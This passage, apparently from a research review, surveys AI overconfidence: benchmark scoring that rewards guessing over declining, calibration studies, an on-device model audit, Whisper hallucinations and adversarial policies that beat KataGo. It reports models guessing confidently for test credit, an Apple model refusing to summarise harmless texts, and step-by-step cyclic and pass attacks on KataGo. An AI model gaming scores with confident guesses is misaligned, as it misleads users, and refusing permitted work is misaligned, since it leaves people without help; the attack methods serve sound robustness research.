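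A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If the model's chance of being right is $p$ and a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero, the score for declining, when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty should therefore be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 version gives 2, an error that the later version corrects.) Answering at 80% confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and answering at 70% confidence has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Giving 0.75 points for declining to answer and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

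Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score that reply lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

The effect can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Of the two, o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini −56.2, although a model that declined every question would beat both with zero.

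One gap in this argument is the step from test scores to a model's behaviour. Developers choose data and methods partly by test scores, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but their proof shows only which behaviour scores best, not that any model learned to guess for that reason. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical".

The other gap is that accuracy tests reward guessing but not false certainty. "Probably 30 September" earns the same point as "30 September". Something else must explain why models leave out the "probably", and human preferences are a plausible candidate. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. A reward model learns this preference by imitating their ratings, and the language model then learns it from the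 reward model.

### What each stage of training does to calibration

The pretraining loss discourages overconfidence, at least on text like the training data. If a model gives too much probability to the statements it rates highly, it can lower its loss by scaling those probabilities down. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of this error, $\delta$, equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling, so it should be small by the end of training. But the loss is an average over the training text, so it hardly constrains confidence on inputs that are rare there.

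Later training doesn't push a model toward good calibration unless developers add that pressure. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. These results cover only one model, which is now old.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied many more models, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They compared the entropy of a model's own text, which measures how unsure the model is at each token, with its average loss on human text. The two are equal when a model is as unsure as it should be. Pretrained models were too unsure, and the gap widened as they wrote more. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that a model occasionally writes a token it rarely saw in training, and its later predictions become more scattered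 because it has to continue from that token.

Larger models were hardly better calibrated on stories and encyclopedia articles. At the rate Cao and colleagues describe, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster with model size on computer code, which contains fewer rare items.

Pretrained models became less confident as the text they generated deteriorated. Training models to follow instructions made them more confident by lowering their entropy, but it raised their loss on human text and left the largest models with too little entropy. This fits the view that training rewards answering over admitting doubt, although entropy measures the spread of possible wordings as well as doubt about facts.

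Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences, which follows pretraining, reduces some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They also point out that a model that never hallucinates must be badly calibrated in their sense, because it would decline to answer far more often than people do in its training text. A loss of calibration after pretraining is therefore not necessarily harmful.

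### Familiar names and the default of declining

In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers examined what determines whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers or declines, by tracing which features activated or suppressed others on particular prompts. They found that features for the assistant's role in a conversation activate features for being unable to answer. Names in general also activate features for unknown names, so the model declines by default.

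Features for a familiar person can override this. When a prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan suppressed the features for declining to answer. Two routes then favoured the answer "basketball". One depended on the features for Jordan, and the other started from the word "sport" and favoured sports in general.

The override can misfire when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. The blogger ht0324 gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, in a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even if the model can't name one of his papers. General routes like the one for "sport" would then still favour an answer of the right type, which may be why the model invents a plausible title.

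Anthropic's researchers also altered these features directly. They could make the model answer as if it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the information. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the features reflect what the model has learned or just how familiar a name is. They chose cases where their method worked, and on many other prompts it gave no satisfactory explanation.

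An "I don't know" feature can also become more active for reasons other than missing knowledge. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that this happened when a Haiku model played the role of a child, on a question it normally answers correctly.

Other researchers found similar features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and changed its behaviour by altering them. They also found features that predict wrong answers. They tested only English. The direct evidence comes from one commercial model and one small open one, which is too little to show that most language models work this way.

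The circuit only partly fits the incentive view. A model trained to answer everything would not decline by default, so Claude's later training probably rewarded some admissions of ignorance. The error in the Karpathy example comes from treating a familiar name as a sign of a known fact. That is closer to the representation view, and to the earlier case in which a detector misses an unfamiliar machine because of a familiar dog.

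### An audit of a model on consumer devices

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers use on its devices. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and counted an answer as confident if its stated confidence was at least 80 out of 100. They also gave it 310 harmless texts to summarise and compared it with three other small models.

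| Measure | Apple | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers to false-premise questions | 69% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Refusals to summarise harmless text | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual answers that were confident and wrong | 68% | 66% | 36% | 54% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 47% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On ordinary factual questions, the Apple model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. Its expected calibration error was 70 points, so only about 29% of its answers were right. Pandey and colleagues treat the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as more informative, because a model that always states confidence near 99 will have a large calibration error if it is often wrong. By that measure, stated confidence was useless in all four models.

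The wording of the Apple model's confident answers didn't reliably show which were right either. A classifier that used 15 visible properties, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, separated the right answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of only 55%.

But when Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers to the same question and checked whether they agreed, the AUROC rose to 75% on trivia and 79% on mathematics. In their test, a filter that declined to answer when the samples disagreed cut confident answers to questions with false premises from 75% to 3%. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The model's outputs therefore contained information about its doubt that its stated confidence lacked, as the incentive view predicts. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't grade stated confidence, so a model that always states 99 loses no points for it.

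A reward for answering can't explain why the Apple model refused 57 harmless texts. The refusal rate stayed the same under Apple's more permissive safety setting, and the model wasn't generally cautious, since it refused under 1% of 150 answerable control questions. The refusals probably come from safety measures that respond to something in the texts, and probably have little to do with doubt. The comparison between companies is also rough, because the Apple model ran on a laptop with a fixed answer format and the others ran through an online service.

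### Scoring that makes declining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether stating the penalty changes what models do. They gave four leading models the SimpleQA questions, with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. They also tried a check in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with 1-point penalty, rule unstated | Score with rule stated | Score with rule stated and check |
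|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When scores included the penalty, the check raised every score. Stating the rule in the prompt also helped without the check, though very little for Gemini. So at least some of the guessing is a default that a sentence in the prompt can change.

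When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of questions, down from 63.2%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right, which means it had mostly been declining questions it couldn't answer.

At penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models in the table scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Changing the incentive made them more cautious, but they still answered too many questions that they were likely to get wrong. The confidence itself may therefore also be faulty, which is the explanation under the other three views.

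The trial also changed only the prompts, so it can't show whether accuracy-based scoring during development caused the guessing. To test that, someone would have to train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare them on prompts that don't mention scoring. Questions with typing errors or false premises would show whether any new caution extends to unusual inputs.

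### Go programs have no reason to bluff

The incentive view has the most trouble explaining confident errors by a system that gains nothing from guessing, such as a Go program's value network. The proof that guessing beats declining assumes an option to decline, which the network lacks, and its training rewards accurate predictions of who will win. If it predicts a 99% chance of winning in positions that the program wins half the time, its average cross-entropy loss is 2.31 per position, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. Training therefore penalizes false certainty heavily wherever such positions occur, yet a later section describes a program that put its chance of winning at about 99% in lost positions.

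Defenders can reply that confident errors may have several causes. Kalai and colleagues themselves name others, including false training data, models that can't represent the task and unfamiliar questions. A Go program might be wrongly certain because its training left out a situation, while a language model might answer firmly because its training discouraged admitting doubt.

This reply is reasonable, but it limits the view to systems that can decline or hedge, and it requires a way to tell the causes apart. A gap between internal and stated confidence, like the one in Ferdous's small experiment on blurred photographs, would suggest that rewards for answering are the cause. If the internal probability is close to 100%, as it is for the Go program, changing the reward for declining won't correct it.

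## How confidence changes as images, sound and text are degraded

Researchers can test the four views by degrading inputs in measured steps and recording accuracy and confidence at each step. The results depend on the kind of degradation and on whether the model was overconfident or underconfident on clean inputs.

### From clean photographs to graded damage

Guo and colleagues compared an early 5-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The early network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration also got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. All these measurements used ordinary test images, and the methods they tried for correcting confidence rely on new inputs resembling the ones used to fit the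 correction.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C collection let researchers test systems on gradually degraded images. It applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. Ferdous credits Ovadia and colleagues (2019) with showing in the same year that confidence estimates get worse when test data differ from training data. Studies since then have usually found that calibration and accuracy decline together as corruption increases.

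Newer image networks don't always follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older types of network with three newer ones that had more pretraining and stronger safeguards against overfitting. On clean photographs, ConvNeXt, a newer network, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4 points, while the Vision Transformer, an older one, was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer networks were underconfident, and as corruption increased, their accuracy fell but their calibration improved.

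Confidence can move closer to accuracy without responding fully to the damage. Suppose a network is right 85% of the time on clean photographs, with an average confidence of 75%, and corruption lowers its accuracy to 60% and its confidence to 62%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, although accuracy fell by 25 points and confidence by only 13. Hekler and colleagues found that corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations. The newer networks started with too little confidence, so this shift brought them closer to the right level. The shift was also smaller in the newer networks, so their initial underconfidence doesn't explain the whole improvement.

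Temperature scaling can remove this advantage. When fitted on clean photographs, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE on them from 9.4 to 1.6 points. But it raised the ECE of EVA, another of the newer networks, by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two highest corruption severities. In the example above, adding 10 points of confidence everywhere would calibrate the network perfectly on clean photographs but leave it 12 points overconfident on corrupted ones.

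Artificial corruption may not represent the changes networks meet in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on images from other scanners, hospitals and places. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. For a single network, the most effective correction was fitted partly on pictures of textures unrelated to the task. Better calibration on shifted images often came with worse calibration on familiar ones, which suggests that such corrections work partly by lowering confidence on all images.

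Pretraining doesn't protect a network from every kind of damage, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 pretrained networks on satellite images and found that ECE rose steeply as corruption increased. Cloud and sensor noise harmed calibration and accuracy the most, while motion blur had little effect on either. The best-calibrated network under cloud was only average under blur. Networks pretrained on satellite images lost more calibration, relative to their starting level, than general-purpose ones.

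### Why confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't

Most damage weakens the evidence in an image, but some strengthens misleading details. Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, separated the strength of the evidence from its reliability. They had three types of network judge which way striped patterns were tilted. In one experiment, they raised the contrast of the stripes, which makes the task easier, and added noise, which makes it harder. They balanced the two so average accuracy stayed at about 70%. Confidence still rose in every network and in all three versions of the experiment.

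Their explanation depends on the score that the network computes before it converts the score to a confidence. Suppose a positive score $s$ means "clockwise" and a negative one "counterclockwise", with confidence

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|s|}}$$

If the scores for clockwise patterns average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, about 69% of them are positive, and the network is right that often. Doubling both the average and the standard deviation leaves accuracy unchanged, but a score of 2 becomes 4, which raises the network's confidence from 88% to 98%. Shekhar and Rahnev measured the networks' scores and found that the averages for the two kinds of pattern moved further apart and the scores for each kind spread out.

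This resembles the extrapolation view, because a stronger input pushes scores outwards whether or not the answer is right, but the input doesn't have to be far from the training data. A lack of examples is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks had trained on a wide range of contrasts and noise levels. The effect remained after temperature scaling. Overall confidence was usually above 90%, but it was still higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones.

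### Video, sound and text that disagree

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested ten models that take video, sound and text together. At first, all three channels depict the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers then replace some channels with material about other things, chosen separately for each channel. They call this corruption, but every channel remains clear, so the results concern unusual combinations of inputs rather than degraded inputs.

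The questions ask for a fact about the thing depicted, such as how many strings a guitar has. Each question has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other things, and declining to answer. Human annotators decided which response each set of inputs supported. They nearly always judged that one intact channel was enough to answer, and that declining was correct when all three channels had changed.

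The table gives results for two of the models on AI-generated video and sound when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Confidence is the probability the model gave to the option it chose.

| Channels replaced | Declining correct, according to annotators | Gemini 2.5: correct | Gemini 2.5: declined | Gemini 2.5: confidence | VideoLLaMA2: correct | VideoLLaMA2: declined | VideoLLaMA2: confidence |
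|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.5% | 1.2% | 99.7% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 91.0% | 5.5% | 99.3% | 83.8% | 2.5% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 70.5% | 20.0% | 98.5% | 68.2% | 5.0% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 60.0% | 59.6% | 96.9% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 72.8% |

With two channels replaced, Gemini's accuracy was 26 points lower than with none replaced, but its confidence was only about 1 point lower. This comparison exaggerates the problem because Gemini declined to answer a fifth of the two-replacement questions, and the benchmark counts nearly all of these refusals as wrong. They make up about two thirds of Gemini's errors on those questions, though declining is arguably reasonable when two of the three channels have been replaced. The confidence figure also includes the probability that Gemini assigned to declining.

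The results are harder to excuse when all three channels were replaced. Declining to answer was almost always correct, but Gemini picked a factual answer about 40% of the time. Its confidence averaged 96.9% overall, so even if it was 100% confident whenever it declined, it must have averaged at least about 92% on the factual answers. VideoLLaMA2's confidence fell much further, by 20 points, but its accuracy fell by 75 points.

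In six of the eight models for which the researchers had token probabilities, step-by-step reasoning raised confidence to nearly 100% regardless of how many channels disagreed. This may be due more to how the researchers measured confidence than to the models themselves. They used the probability of the final answer letter, and once a model has written a paragraph concluding that the answer is B, "B" is almost certain to come next. Any doubt would show up in whether the model reached a different conclusion when it reasoned through the question again.

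Reasoning brought most models' overall rates of declining to answer closer to the annotators', mainly because the models declined less often when one channel was still intact. But when all three channels were replaced, Gemini 2.0 declined to answer 81% of questions without reasoning and 51% with it.

The models' reliance on text may explain some of the high confidence. Accuracy averaged 80% when only the text was intact, 69% when only the video was, and 36% when only the sound was. If a model largely ignores video and sound, a conflict between them and the text will hardly affect its confidence. This is similar to feature collapse, in which a network loses the information that would have shown that an input was unusual.

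### Dark photographs and the limits of temperature scaling

Ferdous compared stated and internal confidence on the same answers, which tests the incentive view's prediction that only internal confidence falls as inputs get worse. Two small models chose one of four names for the dish in a photograph degraded by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting or loss of resolution, each at three strengths.

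Five of the six settings did little harm to Qwen2-VL-2B, which still got at least 87% of answers right. In most of these five, as on clean photographs, internal confidence was much better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This fits the incentive view, but the evidence again comes from very few errors.

The strongest low-light setting cut brightness to 15% and added noise. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would achieve, but stated confidence fell by only 3 points and internal confidence by 6. The AUROC was 68% for stated confidence and 62% for internal confidence, a difference too small to mean much with 100 photographs. SmolVLM, the other model, dropped from 97% to 42% accuracy, and the AUROC of its internal confidence was 54%. In this case, the models' token probabilities gave little sign of the errors, so there was no clear warning for their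 answers to include.

Ferdous then tried to correct Qwen2-VL's confidence with a temperature fitted on undamaged photographs. For a single confidence $c$, a temperature $T$ gives the new value

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{1-c}{c}\right)^{1/T}}$$

The best temperature was 0.5 because the model was underconfident on clean photographs, where it was nearly always right but its confidence was usually 90%. Temperatures below 1 raise any confidence that is above 50%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises 90% to 98.8%. ECE on these photographs fell from 9.0 points to 0.2.

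On the darkest photographs, the same correction raised confidence from 87% to 97.8%, although only 22% of the answers were right. ECE rose from 65.0 to 75.6 points. A temperature above 1 would have reduced ECE on these photographs but made the model more underconfident on clean ones.

Changing the temperature could not have shown which dark photographs the model had classified correctly. In the formula, a higher $c$ always gives a higher $c'$, so the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. With several classes, dividing the logits can slightly reorder the answers, but two inputs with identical logits always get identical confidence. Separating right answers from wrong ones requires further information, which is why Ferdous recommends checking an image's quality before it reaches the model.

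The models in this test couldn't refuse to answer. Ferdous cites a study by Borszukovszki and colleagues (2025) of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, which are larger and could refuse. Their stated confidence became less well calibrated as noise, blur or compression increased, and models that refused more often were better calibrated. These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

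### Irrelevant and false passages

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the model's prompt, but these passages are often unhelpful. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with passages from Wikipedia. Each model's stated confidence had an average ECE above 40 points.

To find out how much the passages contributed, the researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. The unhelpful passages were irrelevant, related to the topic but uninformative, or written to support a wrong answer. Adding them removed no information, since the helpful passage was always included.

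When false passages contradicted the helpful one, the models' average confidence stayed about the same, though a careful reader would have become less sure. ECE rose and AUROC fell. Irrelevant passages increased confidence, though they should not affect it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models treat additional text as additional evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, irrelevant passages reduced the AUROC by 8.6%, almost as much as the 9.1% reduction from false ones.

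The incentive view explains why stated confidence might stay high, but not why it would rise when someone adds irrelevant text. The main comparison doesn't include token probabilities, so it can't show whether they indicated uncertainty that the models' stated confidence did not.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 examples that included unhelpful passages, teaching them to judge whether the passages were useful before answering. They report that ECE improved by 10.9% on questions like those in training and by 8.0% on others. The coverage view predicts a gain from such examples, but the training also changed what the models had to write, so the examples alone may not explain the gain.

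### Typing errors and misleading sentences

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options without writing any text. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Delaunay added typos to 5%, 10% or 20% of the longer words but left words like "not" alone so that the typos wouldn't reverse the meaning.

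Larger models were generally less affected by errors in 20% of these words. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, changed 17% of its decisions and lost 10 points of accuracy. Two models with 4 and 9 billion parameters each changed 8.3% of their decisions, and another with 9 billion changed 5%.

The smallest model's ECE rose by only 3 points (95% interval −2 to +9), which is weak evidence that its confidence fell along with its accuracy. The interval includes a rise of 9 points, which would mean that confidence had barely fallen despite a 10-point loss of accuracy. Most of the other changes in ECE after typing errors were also small and uncertain. In a test of judging how urgently patients needed care, typing errors made little difference to accuracy or calibration.

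Error-free sentences caused more trouble when their wording was misleading. Delaunay used a test called HANS, which contains pairs such as "The nurse beside the pilot laughed" and "The pilot laughed", where the second sentence appears word for word in the first but doesn't follow from it. The smallest model had 88% confidence and 66% accuracy on HANS, and its ECE was 21 points, compared with 4 on ordinary sentence pairs. The four larger models had ECEs between 3 and 9 points on HANS. The smallest model apparently treated the overlap in wording as evidence that the second sentence followed from the first. This fits the representation view, because familiar parts produced a confident answer even though their arrangement changed the meaning.

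Temperature scaling reduced the smallest model's ECE on HANS from 21 to 4 points. Unlike the correction for dark photographs, this temperature was apparently fitted to other examples from the same test. Temperature scaling can remove average overconfidence when developers have labelled examples of the unusual inputs, but they often won't know in advance what those inputs will be.

Delaunay's results for Gemma4-8B also show that stated confidence is sometimes the better measure. On ordinary pairs, the model's ECE was 5 points when it wrote out its probabilities and 29 when Delaunay read them from its first token. On HANS, the written probabilities did worse, with an ECE of 38 points compared with 14 for the token probabilities. The answer format also changed accuracy, so the two measures weren't compared on the same answers.

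### Speech recognisers that transcribe silence

Silence and noise are a simple test for speech recognisers because the correct transcript is empty. Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, often produces fluent sentences anyway. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played it many kinds of sound without speech and found that it repeatedly invented the same phrases. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the non-speech clips, including repeated acknowledgments and phrases typical of subtitles.

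Transcripts of people speaking can also contain invented text. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. These errors were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

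The subtitle phrases suggest a version of the coverage view in which the training data included silent clips but with the wrong labels. If some training recordings paired silence with subtitle text, Whisper learned to produce that text in silence. Testing may also have hidden the problem. The usual measure, word error rate, compares a transcript with what someone said, so it doesn't cover clips in which nobody speaks. A model that invents text for such clips isn't penalized, as the incentive view predicts.

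*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier could detect invented text from activations in the part of Whisper that processes sound. The signal was clearer in deeper layers. Altering a small set of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features while the model ran cut the share of non-speech clips that produced text from 73% to 14% in Whisper small and from 87% to 27% in large-v3, but slightly increased errors on real speech.

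The change in output shows that these features affect what Whisper writes, but not that they represent uncertainty. They might only respond to the absence of a voice, which would be just as useful for preventing the error. The rate was 87% here but 40.3% in the earlier test of large-v3, which shows how much it depends on the choice of clips and settings.

Other remedies work outside the model or retrain it. Barański and colleagues delete common invented phrases from finished transcripts, which risks removing phrases that someone really said. A voice detector can also screen the audio first, but *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that a widely used detector was right on only 61% of clips of everyday noises. The paper's retrained Whisper produced over 80% less invented text without becoming less accurate on speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that the standard model still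 wrote sentences in a test on 1,810 clips of room noise, music and other sounds without speech.

### Which predictions hold up

The extrapolation view fits these measurements worst. Confidence rose in the experiments on contrast and on irrelevant passages, but the inputs in those experiments were not far outside the range of the training data in the sense of the ReLU theorem. More often, confidence fell when accuracy did, but by much less. Partial reversion to a constant guess would produce that pattern, though it can't explain why Qwen2-VL stayed so confident on dark photographs with four equally likely answers.

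The incentive view correctly predicts the gap between stated and internal confidence under mild damage. It doesn't explain why both stayed high on the darkest photographs, or Gemini's token probabilities when all three channels disagreed. Training that rewards answers could have raised the token probabilities too, but then the gap would no longer show that incentives were the cause.

Whisper's activations support the representation view, as does the earlier finding that SAE features detected typing errors better than the spread of a model's output probabilities did. A model can evidently contain signs of a problem that don't show up in its answer or its token probabilities. But researchers found these signs in Whisper by training a classifier on examples of the failure, and the classifier might not work on kinds of sound missing from those examples.

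Few of these experiments test the coverage view directly, because they mostly compare finished models whose training differed in many ways. Fine-tuning on unhelpful passages and fitting corrections on unrelated images both helped, but neither result shows what the original training data lacked. The matched-model comparison suggested earlier for typing errors would also work for images and sound, especially if researchers recorded stated confidence, token probabilities and internal activations as the damage increased.

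## How superhuman Go programs lose to simple, unusual play

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the game it lost, AlphaGo made its decisive mistake at move 79, right after a surprising move by Lee. Demis Hassabis, the head of its developer, DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo's value network put its chance of winning at about 70% then, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87.

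A single game is weak evidence about calibration, since a program that estimates a 70% chance of winning should lose three such games in ten. The program also made its mistake only in response to an exceptional move by a champion. KataGo, a later and much stronger program, fails in more puzzling ways. It loses to opponents that play like beginners, in positions a beginner could judge, while estimating its chance of winning at over 99%.

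### Capturing a ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is usually safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

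The most reliable attack on KataGo is the cyclic attack, which depends on a ring of KataGo's own stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by the researchers who discovered it, outlines the main steps:

1. The attacker builds a small group in an area that KataGo then surrounds.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties.
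4. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere.
5. The attacker fills the last liberty and captures the ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical game against KataGo's June 2022 network. KataGo's estimated chance of winning rose above 90% before move 10. The attacker started its inside group at move 20 and began encircling KataGo's ring from outside at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert thought that even someone with only a few months' experience might have found a saving move.

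### Why a network might misjudge a ring

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a 2023 comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network used convolutional layers, which update each point on the board using the points around it. To count a large group's liberties, the network must pass information from stone to stone through many layers. Wu suggested that the network learns to add up liberties along the way, and that the count goes wrong when a group loops back to itself.

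A simplified version shows the problem. Number the stones of a group from 1 to $n$, and let $l_i$ be the number of liberties beside stone $i$. At each step, every stone passes the next one a running count, made up of its own liberties and the count it has just received:

$$c_{i+1}(t+1) = l_i + c_i(t)$$

In a straight row, the first stone receives nothing, so the counts stop growing once they have travelled the length of the row. In a ring, stone $n$ passes its count back to stone 1 and the liberties are added again on every lap. After $k$ laps, each count is

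$$k\,(l_1 + l_2 + \dots + l_n)$$

A ring of 20 stones with 3 liberties would be counted as having 3 liberties after 20 steps and 12 after 80. A group with 3 liberties can be in serious danger, while one with 12 is rarely at risk. To count correctly, the network would need to track where each liberty came from or which parts of the ring it had already covered, which Wu expected to require a more complicated method. Large rings are very rare in ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn one.

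The explanation would also account for the high confidence. If the ring were safe, KataGo would have an enormous lead and would almost always win from there, so the 99% estimate would be a reasonable conclusion from a wrong count.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues found the attack by training a second program, the adversary, against fixed versions of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's network started from random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. In its tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves. It first played an early, weak version of KataGo. As it started to win, it faced later versions and versions that searched more deeply.

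The first adversary used a different method, the pass attack. A Go game ends when both players pass. The adversary claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would usually agree that those stones were lost and remove them. The computer rules used in KataGo's training count them unless KataGo captures them first, so KataGo lost if it passed too early. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's June 2022 network playing without search.

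In a sample of 250 of these games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% in every game. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network was far more accurate, estimating its own chance of winning at 98.6% when it won 98.8% of the games. A network can evidently learn to judge such positions if it trains on them, as the coverage view predicts.

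Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this modified version, but a new adversary trained against the modified version found the cyclic attack. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players, yet the new adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the June 2022 network with the passing rule. Against the same network without the rule, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

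More search helps. Given 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had thrown away a win at 1,600. But those positions came from an earlier adversary. The final adversary's traps took longer to play out, with an average of about eight moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture, compared with six before. In five positions from games it lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

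The adversary is poor at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games. It beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness that beginners don't have.

People can use the weakness too. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a professional lose. The adversary also beat other programs without further training, winning 6.1% of games against the final version of Leela Zero, released in February 2021, and 3.5% against the final version of ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a beginner should have almost no chance against either program.

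### Near-certainty until one move before capture

For most of a typical cyclic game, the June 2022 network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games, the estimate fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

If KataGo had reverted to a constant guess, its estimate would have been closer to 50%. The extrapolation view fits no better, because the error can depend on a single stone, and one stone can't move a position far from the training data in the sense of the ReLU theorem. Wang and colleagues compared positions containing a complete ring with nearly identical ones in which they had broken the ring by changing or moving a stone or two. The change did not affect who was winning, which moves were best or how many liberties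 the groups had, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

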